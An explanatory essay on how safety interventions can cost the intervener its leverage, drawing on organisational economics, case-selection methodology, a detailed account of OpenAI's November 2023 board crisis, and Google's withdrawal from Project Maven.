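# How safety interventions can destroy the intervener's own leverage, and how to avoid it

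## What leverage is and how a safety intervention can use it up

People who stop something for the sake of safety sometimes lose the power that let them stop it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking the board to resign, Fortune (2023) reported. Within days, Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors who had voted to remove him had left the board.

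An intervener is a person, board, company, agency or state that halts, removes, recalls or bans something for safety reasons. Leverage is the ability to change what others do, now and later. It can come from a post, a market position, a resource that other people need, or being believed. Future leverage matters because an inspector who closes a factory this year will probably want to close another one some day.

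An outside option is what a party can do if it refuses to go along, such as moving to a rival employer or buying from another supplier. Displacement happens when someone else takes over an activity after the intervener stops or withdraws. This is the usual worry about decisions like Google's in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

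The worst case is backfire, in which the intervener loses leverage, a less cautious actor gains control, and the risk ends up higher than if the intervener had not acted. All three conditions must hold. An intervention is durable if its effect lasts and the intervener can still act afterward.

Halts also differ in who has to stop. In a unilateral halt, one actor stops regardless of what others do. In a moratorium, everyone doing a certain kind of activity stops temporarily, by agreement or by order. In a conditional pause, the intervener stops but states beforehand the terms on which it will resume if others do not follow.

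### Formal and real authority

Suppose the articles of an engineering software company let the board dismiss the manager by a simple majority. The eighty engineers who understand the code can resign the next morning, and a nearby competitor is hiring. The board has the right to choose the manager, but the company would not survive if the engineers left over its choice.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They point out that shareholders have limited control over their board, which top executives may dominate, and that those executives often rubber-stamp proposals from the divisions below them.

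What drives a wedge between the two in their model is information. A principal (a board, for instance) and an agent (its management) face several projects that look the same until somebody investigates. The board learns the payoffs with probability E, management learns them with probability e, and each pays for the investigation in effort. An informed board picks its own favourite. An uninformed board approves whatever an informed management suggests, since choosing blind could land it with something much worse. The board's expected payoff is

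E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

where B is the profit from the board's favourite project, α is the fraction of that profit the board can expect from management's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of finding out.

For example, if E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the board decides 20% of the time and management decides 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The board has full formal authority because it can overrule management at any time, but it controls only a fifth of the decisions.

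Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority from superiors to subordinates, including an overloaded superior and an urgent decision. Both conditions usually hold in an emergency. Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's does better by withholding information, because an informed superior will overrule him. This is a problem for any board whose job is to restrain management, because the board is likely to hear less as the two disagree more.

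The part of the paper closest to a safety intervention concerns a principal that lets the agent act and can step in afterwards, but loses a lot by doing so. The paper's examples include impeaching a president and a corporate takeover. Such a principal tolerates small disagreements and steps in only when it would lose more by letting the agent's decision stand. A safety intervener should also count the influence it would lose over all later decisions, which is easy to overlook because it isn't an explicit expense.

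The basic model doesn't cover the engineers who walk out, because every decision in it leaves the subordinate no worse off than if nothing had happened, so nobody has a reason to quit. Quitting comes up only in a variant where the superior's favourite project can hurt the subordinate badly. An older definition by Herbert Simon, which Aghion and Tirole quote in a footnote, fits the case better. Simon's worker accepts the boss's authority only over actions inside an "area of acceptance", so an order outside that area is really a request.

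Something similar to the invented example happened in advertising, though it didn't involve safety. In 1994 American fund managers with 30% of the shares in Saatchi & Saatchi opposed a generous option package for its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. According to Chicago Booth's *The Governance of the New Enterprise*, an account of work by the finance professors Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, Saatchi left and several key executives followed. They and Saatchi's brother Charles joined him in founding a rival agency, which soon took many important accounts from the old one. The fund managers had the right to oppose the package, but using it seriously damaged the company they partly owned.

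Rajan and Zingales explain this by outside options. In the big industrial firms of the early twentieth century, specialised workers had few other possible employers, so formal authority was mostly real authority too. Once competitors could hire the same people, owning the buildings was no longer enough to give a firm real authority over them. They argue that people stay because they can produce more with the firm than without it. A stockbroker who depends on the firm's analysts and systems has more to lose by disobeying than one whose clients would follow her anywhere.

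One anecdote told in hindsight is weak evidence for a general theory, and an advertising agency is close to the extreme case because most of its value lies in its staff, who can leave. A nuclear power station would still have its reactor if its staff resigned. How far formal authority falls short of real authority therefore depends on the industry, and an intervener has to assess it in each case.

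### Three ways to lose leverage

- The intervener loses its post. A hospital's safety director suspends a star surgeon, the other surgeons threaten to leave, and the trustees replace the director.
- A rival takes the intervener's place. A manufacturer stops selling a toxic solvent, and its customers buy the same solvent from a plant with worse ventilation.
- People stop believing the intervener. An inspector twice evacuates the valley below a dam that holds, and at the third order half the valley stays at home.

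In the hospital and solvent cases, the other side has an outside option, since the surgeons can work at other hospitals and the customers can buy from another supplier. The dam inspector has a different problem, which is that people may ignore warnings after false alarms. The evidence for this is more mixed than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

Tornado warnings are a useful test because about 75% of those in the United States are false alarms. Casualty records from 1986 to 2004 suggest that false alarms do harm, since deaths and injuries were higher where false alarms were more common, other things being equal. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) found no such effect on behaviour. In its four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate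 than they are, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Perhaps most people don't keep count. But surveys of behaviour are weaker evidence than casualties, so they don't settle the disagreement.

Staying silent can also damage credibility. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms against catastrophic loss* (2026) draws together work on volcanic eruptions, which indicates that repeated false alarms can make the public less willing to respond, but also that a missed eruption can destroy trust in the institution that missed it. False alarms do the most damage when people read an alert as a yes-or-no prediction that keeps failing. Earlier warnings don't necessarily reduce the attention later ones get. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon of the AI company Anthropic drew more than 100 million views in September 2026, according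 to Fortune (2026), compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024. However, people can view a warning without believing it.

### What backfire is not

People use "backfire" loosely to describe almost any intervention that went badly for somebody. Suppose a chemical plant has a one in ten chance of a serious accident over the next decade, and its safety engineer shuts down the oldest production line.

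If management restarts the line a week later and the odds stay at one in ten, the intervention has merely failed. If the line stays shut and the odds fall to one in twenty, but management moves the engineer to a desk job where she can't shut anything down, the intervention worked but used up her leverage. She might reasonably think the result was worth it. If the odds fall and the only consequence for her is that colleagues who lost overtime no longer sit with her at lunch, she has become unpopular but kept all her leverage. Unpopularity reduces leverage only when the people who resent the intervener can act on it, for instance by voting on whether she keeps her job.

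Her intervention backfires only if management dismisses her, gives her powers to someone who approves everything, and runs the line harder than before, so that the odds rise to, say, three in twenty.

The economist Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, gives a reason to be suspicious of claims that an intervention will backfire. He traced the argument that attempts to improve society produce the exact opposite of their aim from Edmund Burke on the French Revolution to Charles Murray on American welfare. He called this the thesis of the perverse effect and distinguished it from the claims that a reform changes nothing or that its downsides are too great. He granted that perverse effects exist, but thought them much rarer than the people who invoke them suggest. More commonly, a side effect cancels only part of the gain. Seat belts may make some drivers careless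 and so cause some accidents, but they are quite unlikely to raise the number of deaths.

In 1936 Colombia passed a land law to turn tenants into owners. By most local accounts it did the reverse, because landlords evicted their tenants. Hirschman became suspicious of this story because people repeated it so automatically. After going through the historical record, he concluded that the law had produced a number of useful results and did not deserve its reputation.

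Hirschman's argument applies only in part to safety interventions. He thought perverse effects were rare because policy-making is usually repetitive, so officials notice a bad tendency and correct it. But an organisation often dismisses a chief executive or pulls out of a market only once, and has no later attempt in which to correct its mistakes. Safety interventions may well backfire more often than welfare reforms. Hirschman's warning about people who tell stories of backfire still applies, because explaining how good intentions produced disaster lets an analyst feel clever and gives opponents of the intervention a useful story.

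### Four questions for every case

The definition of backfire, together with the requirement that the intervener acted for safety, gives four questions to put to any case:

1. Was safety the motive?
2. Did control move?
3. Was the new holder less cautious?
4. What would probably have happened otherwise?

The motive for an intervention is often hard to establish. OpenAI told its staff that safety practices were not the reason for its chief executive's dismissal, according to Fortune's report of November 2023, though much of the public took it for a safety intervention. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, also called the safety story a false narrative. We can still learn something about authority from a case with a doubtful motive, because staff can walk out over a quarrel as easily as over a principle, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens to people who act for safety.

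The question of control is about who has real authority. A change in who formally holds a position is little evidence that control has changed if the same people still make the decisions, and an intervener can keep its title after losing its authority.

Whoever fills the gap isn't necessarily less cautious than the leader who withdrew. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people competed in a simplified technology race and could choose a risky option called Unsafe. Players who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks, and players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often. So when a leader withdraws, the runner-up who takes over may have got there by taking risks, but may be more careful once in front. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a game and can't settle any real case, but they suggest that the new leader's caution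 needs to be checked both before and after the change.

Backfire is defined by comparing the actual risk with what the risk would have been if the intervener had held back. The second is the hardest thing to establish, because nobody has observed it. The political scientist Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, described the difficulty in statistical terms. The degrees of freedom (roughly, the independent information left over to test an explanation) equal the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. With one case and one suspected cause, the result is minus one, so no legitimate causal conclusion follows.

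The analyst therefore has to find more cases, and Fearon sees only two ways to do it. One is to imagine the same case with the cause removed. At the chemical plant, that means asking whether the old line would have leaked had the engineer left it running, but nobody can be sure of the answer. The other is to look for real cases that resemble this one but lack the cause, such as plants where no engineer stepped in. Those plants may differ in something else that matters, though. Engineers tend to shut down lines that already worry them, so the plants with shutdowns were probably more dangerous to begin with. An analyst who overlooked this would find that shutdowns go together with accidents and blame the engineers.

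Fearon asks people who argue from an imagined case to spell out the argument and make it as defensible as they can, but he does not say which method is better. Defending such an argument is easier when the imagined change is small and the prediction covers a short time. For example, one can use evidence to argue about whether the board would have kept its seats until the spring, but mostly not about whether the technology would have been safe.

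### Why the remembered cases mislead

If every case on the list went wrong, even perfect answers to the four questions would not show what makes interventions backfire. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) showed how badly choosing cases this way can mislead. Scholars trying to explain why some poor countries grew quickly had studied the fast growers, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over labour, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped growth.

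Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression seemed to account for 56% of the variation in growth. When she included slow growers from across the developing world, the figure fell to 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Many governments had repressed their workers and got no growth. Geddes wrote that someone who studies only the successes collects "only half the information needed".

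It is easy to make the same mistake with failures. Suppose the intervener had prepared the decision in secret in every famous backfire. Secrecy would look like the cause until someone checked the successful recalls and found that companies had prepared many of those in secret too.

The famous cases are very weak evidence of how common backfire is, because people forget many other interventions before any scholar studies them. A board that falls in a weekend gets books and podcasts, while a recall that prevents an accident gets little coverage because nothing happened. Programmers spent years repairing computer dates before the year 2000, very little broke, and some people later called the effort an overreaction. People also forget interventions that someone quietly reversed, and ones that a nervous official considered but never tried. Some people also have an interest in telling a story of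 backfire, as with the Colombian land law.

Critics of case studies can overstate this. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accept that selection bias is a problem for qualitative research, but they also describe how misunderstandings about the dependent variable, the outcome a study sets out to explain, hindered debates about that bias. A single failure can still show how an intervener lost leverage, including who moved first and what they threatened, but not how often this happens. Geddes's remedy, a random sample of all relevant cases, isn't feasible because nobody keeps a register of safety interventions. The practical substitute is to compare failures with interventions that lasted and check whether the supposed cause appears in both.

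## Finding out who can reverse the decision: the removal of OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's board formally had more freedom to remove its chief executive than most boards do. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money from investors, whose returns it capped. The nonprofit's board governed the whole structure. A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholders could vote the directors out. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) benefits all of humanity. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that most of the directors were independent and that the independent ones held no shares.

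Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI over several years without getting a seat on the board, but its contracts gave it a good deal of power. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents, describes a June 2019 OpenAI memo on Microsoft's right to approve "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes of structure. Those decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Nothing in that account suggests that the list covered the choice of chief executive. The board was able to dismiss Sam Altman without asking Microsoft.

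### Six days in November

The board had six members that autumn. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever sat on it with three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony of October 2025, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That eventually happened after a series of departures. At the outsiders' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo, based largely on screenshots from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared leaks.

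On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Murati that they were about to remove Altman and make her interim chief executive. On Friday she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, ten or fifteen minutes before the board told Altman. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), a report on a later trial, gives the vote as 4–0. At noon in San Francisco the directors told Altman and published their announcement. Their only stated reason was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also predicted "a seamless transition" and wrote that Brockman, whom they had just removed as chairman, would stay at the company. Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned within hours.

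On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea, and by the evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team and matching everyone's pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion.

Sutskever remembered that the board also had a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a proposal to merge the two companies and put Anthropic in charge. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were more open to it. The proposal soon failed because of practical obstacles that he couldn't name. The 2019 agreement would have been a serious obstacle, since it required Microsoft's consent to a merger.

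On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was by then working to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. He also wrote, in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI.

The staff letter came out on Monday with about 500 signatures, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to move to Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. Microsoft had assured them that it had a job for everyone. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees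 may quit unless the board leaves* printed the text, in which the staff complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, which left three directors holding out.

By Tuesday the talks were about who would replace the outgoing directors. Altman texted candidates' names to Microsoft executives, whose replies appear in a later court exhibit. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reported that Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. He testified that the board could have ignored him. Late that night, already Wednesday 22 November on the east coast, OpenAI announced Altman's return. The new board consisted of the technology executive Bret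 Taylor, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

The staff got less than they had demanded. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Altman did not return to it. Taylor and Summers would also oversee an outside review of the affair, as OpenAI (2023) confirmed in its notice of Altman's return. So the holdouts still had some bargaining power, even with 97% of the staff against them.

### Who could undo the dismissal

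The board had formal authority over who was chief executive, but real authority lay with people who could withhold something the company needed to survive.

| Party | What it could withhold | Outside option |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Their work and their knowledge of the models | Jobs at Microsoft, with pay and unvested shares matched |
| Microsoft | Computing power and its support as the largest investor | Hiring the team and building the same products itself |
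| Investors in the pending share sale | Cash for employees' shares | Keeping their money |
| Executives | Running the company and defending the dismissal to staff | Following Altman |

The directors could have learned much about Microsoft's position without telling anyone, by reading contracts in OpenAI's own files. Microsoft supplied the computers and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Nadella later testified that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI, and that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to scatter to its competitors. Even if the board couldn't have predicted that Microsoft would set up a subsidiary within a day, it could have known that Microsoft had the money, computers and licence to continue the work if the staff joined. The offer was also cheap to make. Microsoft never had to pay the $25 billion,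 nearly twice what it had invested, because Altman returned.

The investors' position was also known inside the company. A group led by Thrive Capital was about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the dismissal put the sale in doubt. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale was going ahead again as soon as Altman was back, and put its size at up to $1 billion and possibly more. If employees had sold all of that billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, though some of the stock belonged to other investors and the money is unlikely to have been spread evenly. A director could have seen that the dismissal fell weeks before what was probably the biggest payday of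 many employees' lives.

The staff's reaction was harder to predict. Sutskever testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way", even though he had worked there for eight years. In a 2024 interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner attributed the revolt partly to the share sale and partly to employees hearing the choice described as Altman's immediate return or the end of OpenAI. She also thought that many were afraid of what Altman would do to them if they didn't sign and he came back anyway. If she is right about the fear, the 747 signatures overstate how many people wanted him back, but the board still stood to lose the employees who signed out of fear.

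The four parties' options also strengthened one another. Before Sunday night, an unhappy researcher could quit and join a rival, but would lose their unvested shares and their team. Microsoft's offer let everybody leave together and be paid for their shares. A board that assessed the staff and Microsoft separately would have missed this.

The board seems to have assumed that executives who agreed about the problem would also support the remedy. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots, and Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with her beforehand, as Calcalist reported. In testimony that the court heard in 2026, she still described Altman as "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she had wanted him back. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, quote her as saying that OpenAI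 was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Someone can think the boss is dishonest and also think that sacking him on a Friday with no explanation will wreck the company. The directors could have asked her on Thursday night whether she would stay in the job and defend the decision if Brockman and the senior researchers walked out.

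The last person who could undo the decision was Sutskever, one of the four who made it. He held shares in OpenAI, worth about $5 billion two years later according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), though he testified that losing them did not worry him at the time. He said he changed sides to try to stop the company being destroyed, and called the move "a Hail Mary". He had waited at least a year for a majority against Altman, then reduced that majority after three days by switching sides on Monday.

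### Whether safety was the motive

Shear (2023) wrote in his first statement that he had checked the reasoning before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". He could ask the board about its reasons, but he had accepted the post after a few hours' thought and needed to calm customers and staff. He may also have known little about those reasons. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that he threatened to resign during his three days in charge unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

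The law firm WilmerHale reached the same conclusion after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

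WilmerHale worked for a committee of the new board, and OpenAI released only a summary of the firm's report. Toner and McCauley complained that staff, the press and the public never saw the full report. Outsiders therefore can't check how the firm distinguished a loss of trust from a concern about safety, and the answer depends heavily on that distinction.

Toner's account closely links the board's distrust of Altman to its concern about safety. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman did not tell them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that on multiple occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left them unable to tell whether those processes worked. On this account, the board's job was to check on the company, and it had stopped believing the person it relied on for the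 facts. That problem existed whether or not anyone disagreed about the danger of a particular model.

Much of the sworn testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supports this reading. Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley described the same concerns and said the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

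However, the memo's one concrete safety allegation is weak. It concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model released that autumn, needed review by an internal safety board. Sutskever got the story from Murati and never asked the colleague whom Altman had supposedly misquoted. He testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, and that in hindsight he had only thought he knew.

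There are less flattering explanations. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that weekend that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). Part of the memo is an ordinary office grievance, that Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury sided with him and OpenAI on 18 May 2026 after less than two hours (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but it was deciding Musk's claims, not whether the board had good reason to dismiss Altman.

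Safety seems to have been an indirect motive. The directors wanted to oversee a company whose products they thought could become dangerous, and they had concluded that they couldn't under Altman. Uncertainty about the motive matters little to the question of who can overrule a board, because few of the people who overruled this one knew its motive.

### What became of the nonprofit's control

At first the nonprofit's formal powers did not change. Its board still governed the company, and for a few months it was arguably more independent of management than before, since neither Altman nor Brockman sat on it. But the board's membership had changed, and Microsoft had helped choose the new members. Microsoft also pushed for and got an observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024, saying it no longer needed one, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

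In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, and OpenAI adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee called by Musk's lawyers, testified that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones who left. When a lawyer asked Nadella why none of the board candidates he suggested had a background in safety, he answered that he had not thought safety was the problem.

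The larger change came on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI finished turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a minority stake that OpenAI's lawyers put at about $200 billion. Microsoft received 27%, which Nadella acknowledged was more than the nonprofit had, and its returns are not capped. The foundation may still control the company, because control also depends on who appoints the directors, and OpenAI has said that the foundation still does. GeekWire, however, describes the foundation as a minority shareholder in the company it "had once controlled".

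One of the powers the board lost bears directly on safety. Under the old terms, the board could declare that OpenAI had reached AGI, which would have cut Microsoft off from later models. Now an independent panel has to make any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032 regardless.

Much of the pressure behind all this predated the failed dismissal. Microsoft's veto dates from 2019, the year its finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap on returns was so high that she doubted it was "terribly constraining". By 2022, according to Murati's testimony, staff were working towards a revenue target of $100 million, which Altman had told her mattered for Microsoft's next investment. That investment, of $10 billion, came ten months before the dismissal. David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's lawyers, testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in that deal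 and again in 2025, both times without properly evaluating what it got in return. If he is right, a board that included Toner and McCauley had already allowed one such deal. In 2025 a large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the conversion, so any board that refused to convert would have had to turn down a great deal of money.

However, the conversion did require people on the nonprofit's side to make concessions, and the two directors most worried about oversight had left the board. They would probably have bargained harder. But they might have been off the board by then anyway, since Toner said that Altman was trying to push her out in October 2023.

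It is fairly clear that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats that month because the dismissal failed. Its link to a deal two years later is much less certain, since some kind of conversion would probably have happened even if they had stayed, perhaps on terms somewhat better for the nonprofit.

So the interveners clearly lost leverage. It is harder to say whether the case meets the definition of backfire. Control passed to a chief executive in a stronger position than before and a board with less experience of safety, but nobody can observe how much risk there would have been if the four directors had done nothing. Holding out could also have made things worse, because most of the staff would then have left for Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have had any say over them. Fortune (2023) reported that Shear thought the settlement was the path that "maximized safety",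 and given the situation by Tuesday he was probably right.

### What else the board could have done

WilmerHale criticised the old board for acting on a shortened timetable without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner defended the secrecy as necessary. She said Altman would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board before it could act if he had any inkling of the plan, so the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

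Time also seemed short. Sutskever admitted that he too had at one point supported removing Toner from the board, after she published a paper that he remembered as praising Anthropic. If Altman had succeeded in removing her, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could still have outvoted Altman and Brockman by three to two, but with no vote to spare, and one new director friendly to Altman would have produced a tie. The majority was fragile, though not obviously about to disappear within days. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why the process was rushed, he said that the board was inexperienced and did not mention the majority.

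The need for secrecy before the vote also didn't justify the board's silence afterwards. By Friday afternoon Altman knew everything he needed to know, and McCauley testified that the directors were hearing reports of him and Brockman phoning employees about "an evil coup". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting the executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain itself or resign, and said they would quit otherwise. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation either, although the directors were withholding a 52-page memo.

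The directors had reasons not to publish the memo. It named other executives as possible witnesses, and Sutskever testified that he had spoken to none of those the lawyer asked him about, because "it didn't occur to me". Publishing it would have exposed Murati and spread unchecked claims, with obvious legal risks. But the directors could have written a shorter statement about what they knew at first hand, which included the problems over ChatGPT, the startup fund and the inaccurate safety information. Toner made those points publicly in 2024, when they could no longer affect the outcome. With the share sale in doubt, such a statement might not have stopped the revolt in November 2023, but it would at least have given Murati and Shear an explanation to offer.

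Asking Murati for her support before removing Altman would have revealed little to her, since she already knew about the complaints and had discussed his removal. But if the board had asked on Thursday night and she had refused, she would have known the plan and might have warned him. The board should have asked in October, when two executives were telling the directors that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company and nobody had set a date for removing him.

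The board could also have kept Altman in his post but limited his powers, for instance by requiring its own approval for major releases or having safety staff report to it directly. Employees rarely resign over a change in reporting lines. But Toner's account gives a strong reason to doubt that such limits would have worked. She said the directors had already been trying to set up better structures, and that everything depended on information from Altman, whom they didn't believe. The board can't enforce an approval rule if it learns about releases from Twitter after they happen. Having safety staff report directly to the board would avoid this problem only if they dared to speak up, and Toner thought many employees were afraid to cross Altman.

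The argument for secrecy counts less against adding directors than against the other alternatives, because departures had left the board small and filling seats is normal business that needs no explanation. Four votes out of six would presumably have been enough to elect someone. Two more independent directors would have protected the majority even if Toner had left and Sutskever had changed his mind, and someone who had sat on a large company's board might have asked at the outset what Microsoft would do. However, Altman and Brockman would have had views on every candidate, and a contested search could have lasted for months while Altman lobbied the existing directors.

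None of these steps was sure to work, and a more patient board might have lost to Altman quietly. But the board skipped both the first-hand statement and the question to Murati, which would have taken almost no effort.

### Mapping who can reverse a decision

An intervener can do the first four steps below from documents and a calendar, without alerting anyone.

1. List what has to keep happening for the decision to stand. At OpenAI, people had to come to work on Monday, Microsoft had to keep the computers running, and an interim chief had to want the job. Write down who supplies each thing.
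2. Find each supplier's outside option, including options that do not exist yet. Ask who has the money and the motive to create one over a weekend.
3. Check whether the options combine. Two groups that are harmless separately may be able to leave together.
4. Look for anything of value that the decision would put at risk in the next few months, such as a share sale, a bonus or a contract renewal, and consider waiting until it has gone through.
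5. Ask the few people whose support is indispensable what they would do if the decision met resistance. Whether they agree with the complaint is a separate question. Do this before there is a date to leak.
6. Count the votes again without the least certain supporter. If the majority depends on that person, strengthen it first.
7. Write the explanation that staff and partners will demand on the first day, using facts the intervener can vouch for, and have a lawyer clear it before the vote.
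8. If somebody on the list can still reverse the decision and probably would, bring them in, reduce what they stand to lose, or choose a smaller measure that they would let stand.

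## Estimating who will take over: withdrawal from military AI contracts

OpenAI's board lost because its staff had somewhere else to go. A company that refuses a contract on safety grounds has a similar problem, because its customer can buy from somebody else. The company can usually uphold its refusal, but whether that reduces harm depends on who takes over the work and how they do it.

### Break-even arithmetic

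Four quantities are enough for a rough calculation:

- S is the harm if the company stays and does the work.
- R is the harm if a replacement does it.
- N is the harm if nobody does it.
- L is the harm elsewhere that the company could have prevented with the influence it loses by leaving.

Let p be the chance that the customer finds a replacement. Staying leads to a harm of S. Leaving leads to an expected harm of p × R + (1 − p) × N + L. As long as R is bigger than N, leaving is better if

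p < (S − N − L) / (R − N)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that S is 10, R is 15, N is 0 and L is 2. The limit is then 8/15, or about 53%. If the chance of a replacement is 40%, the expected harm from leaving is 8, which is less than the 10 from staying. If the chance is 80%, the expected harm from leaving rises to 14, and the company should stay.

The table shows the limit for other values of R and L, with S still at 10 and N at 0.

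| | L = −3 | L = 0 | L = 2 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 10 | no limit | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| R = 15 | 87% | 67% | 53% | 33% |
| R = 20 | 65% | 50% | 40% | 25% |

The limit is lower when the replacement is more dangerous or the loss of influence is bigger. L can also be negative, because a company sometimes gains more influence than it loses by refusing, for example when the refusal makes its later warnings more believable.

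An army with a large budget and many willing suppliers will nearly always find a replacement, so p is close to 1. N then hardly matters, and the condition reduces to R + L < S. Either the replacement must do less harm than the company would have, or refusing must gain the company enough influence elsewhere to make up the difference.

Replacement takes time, though. Even if a new supplier is certain to step in, one that needs a year to catch up on a five-year programme will do only 80% of the work, so p is effectively 0.8. The calculation also assumes the work does harm. An officer who believes better image recognition saves civilians would make S negative, and would want the company to stay unless its replacement did the job better.

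### Google and Project Maven

Google started work on Project Maven in late 2017 and kept it quiet until journalists exposed it in March 2018. Its software labelled objects in drone footage to help Air Force analysts identify targets. The Intercept reported that thousands of employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and swear off "warfare technology", and that several resigned. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) puts the number who left at a dozen or more. Management told staff that the project was worth "only" $9 million, but leaks showed that executives hoped for $250 million a year and a way into other defence work. On 1 June 2018, Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019.

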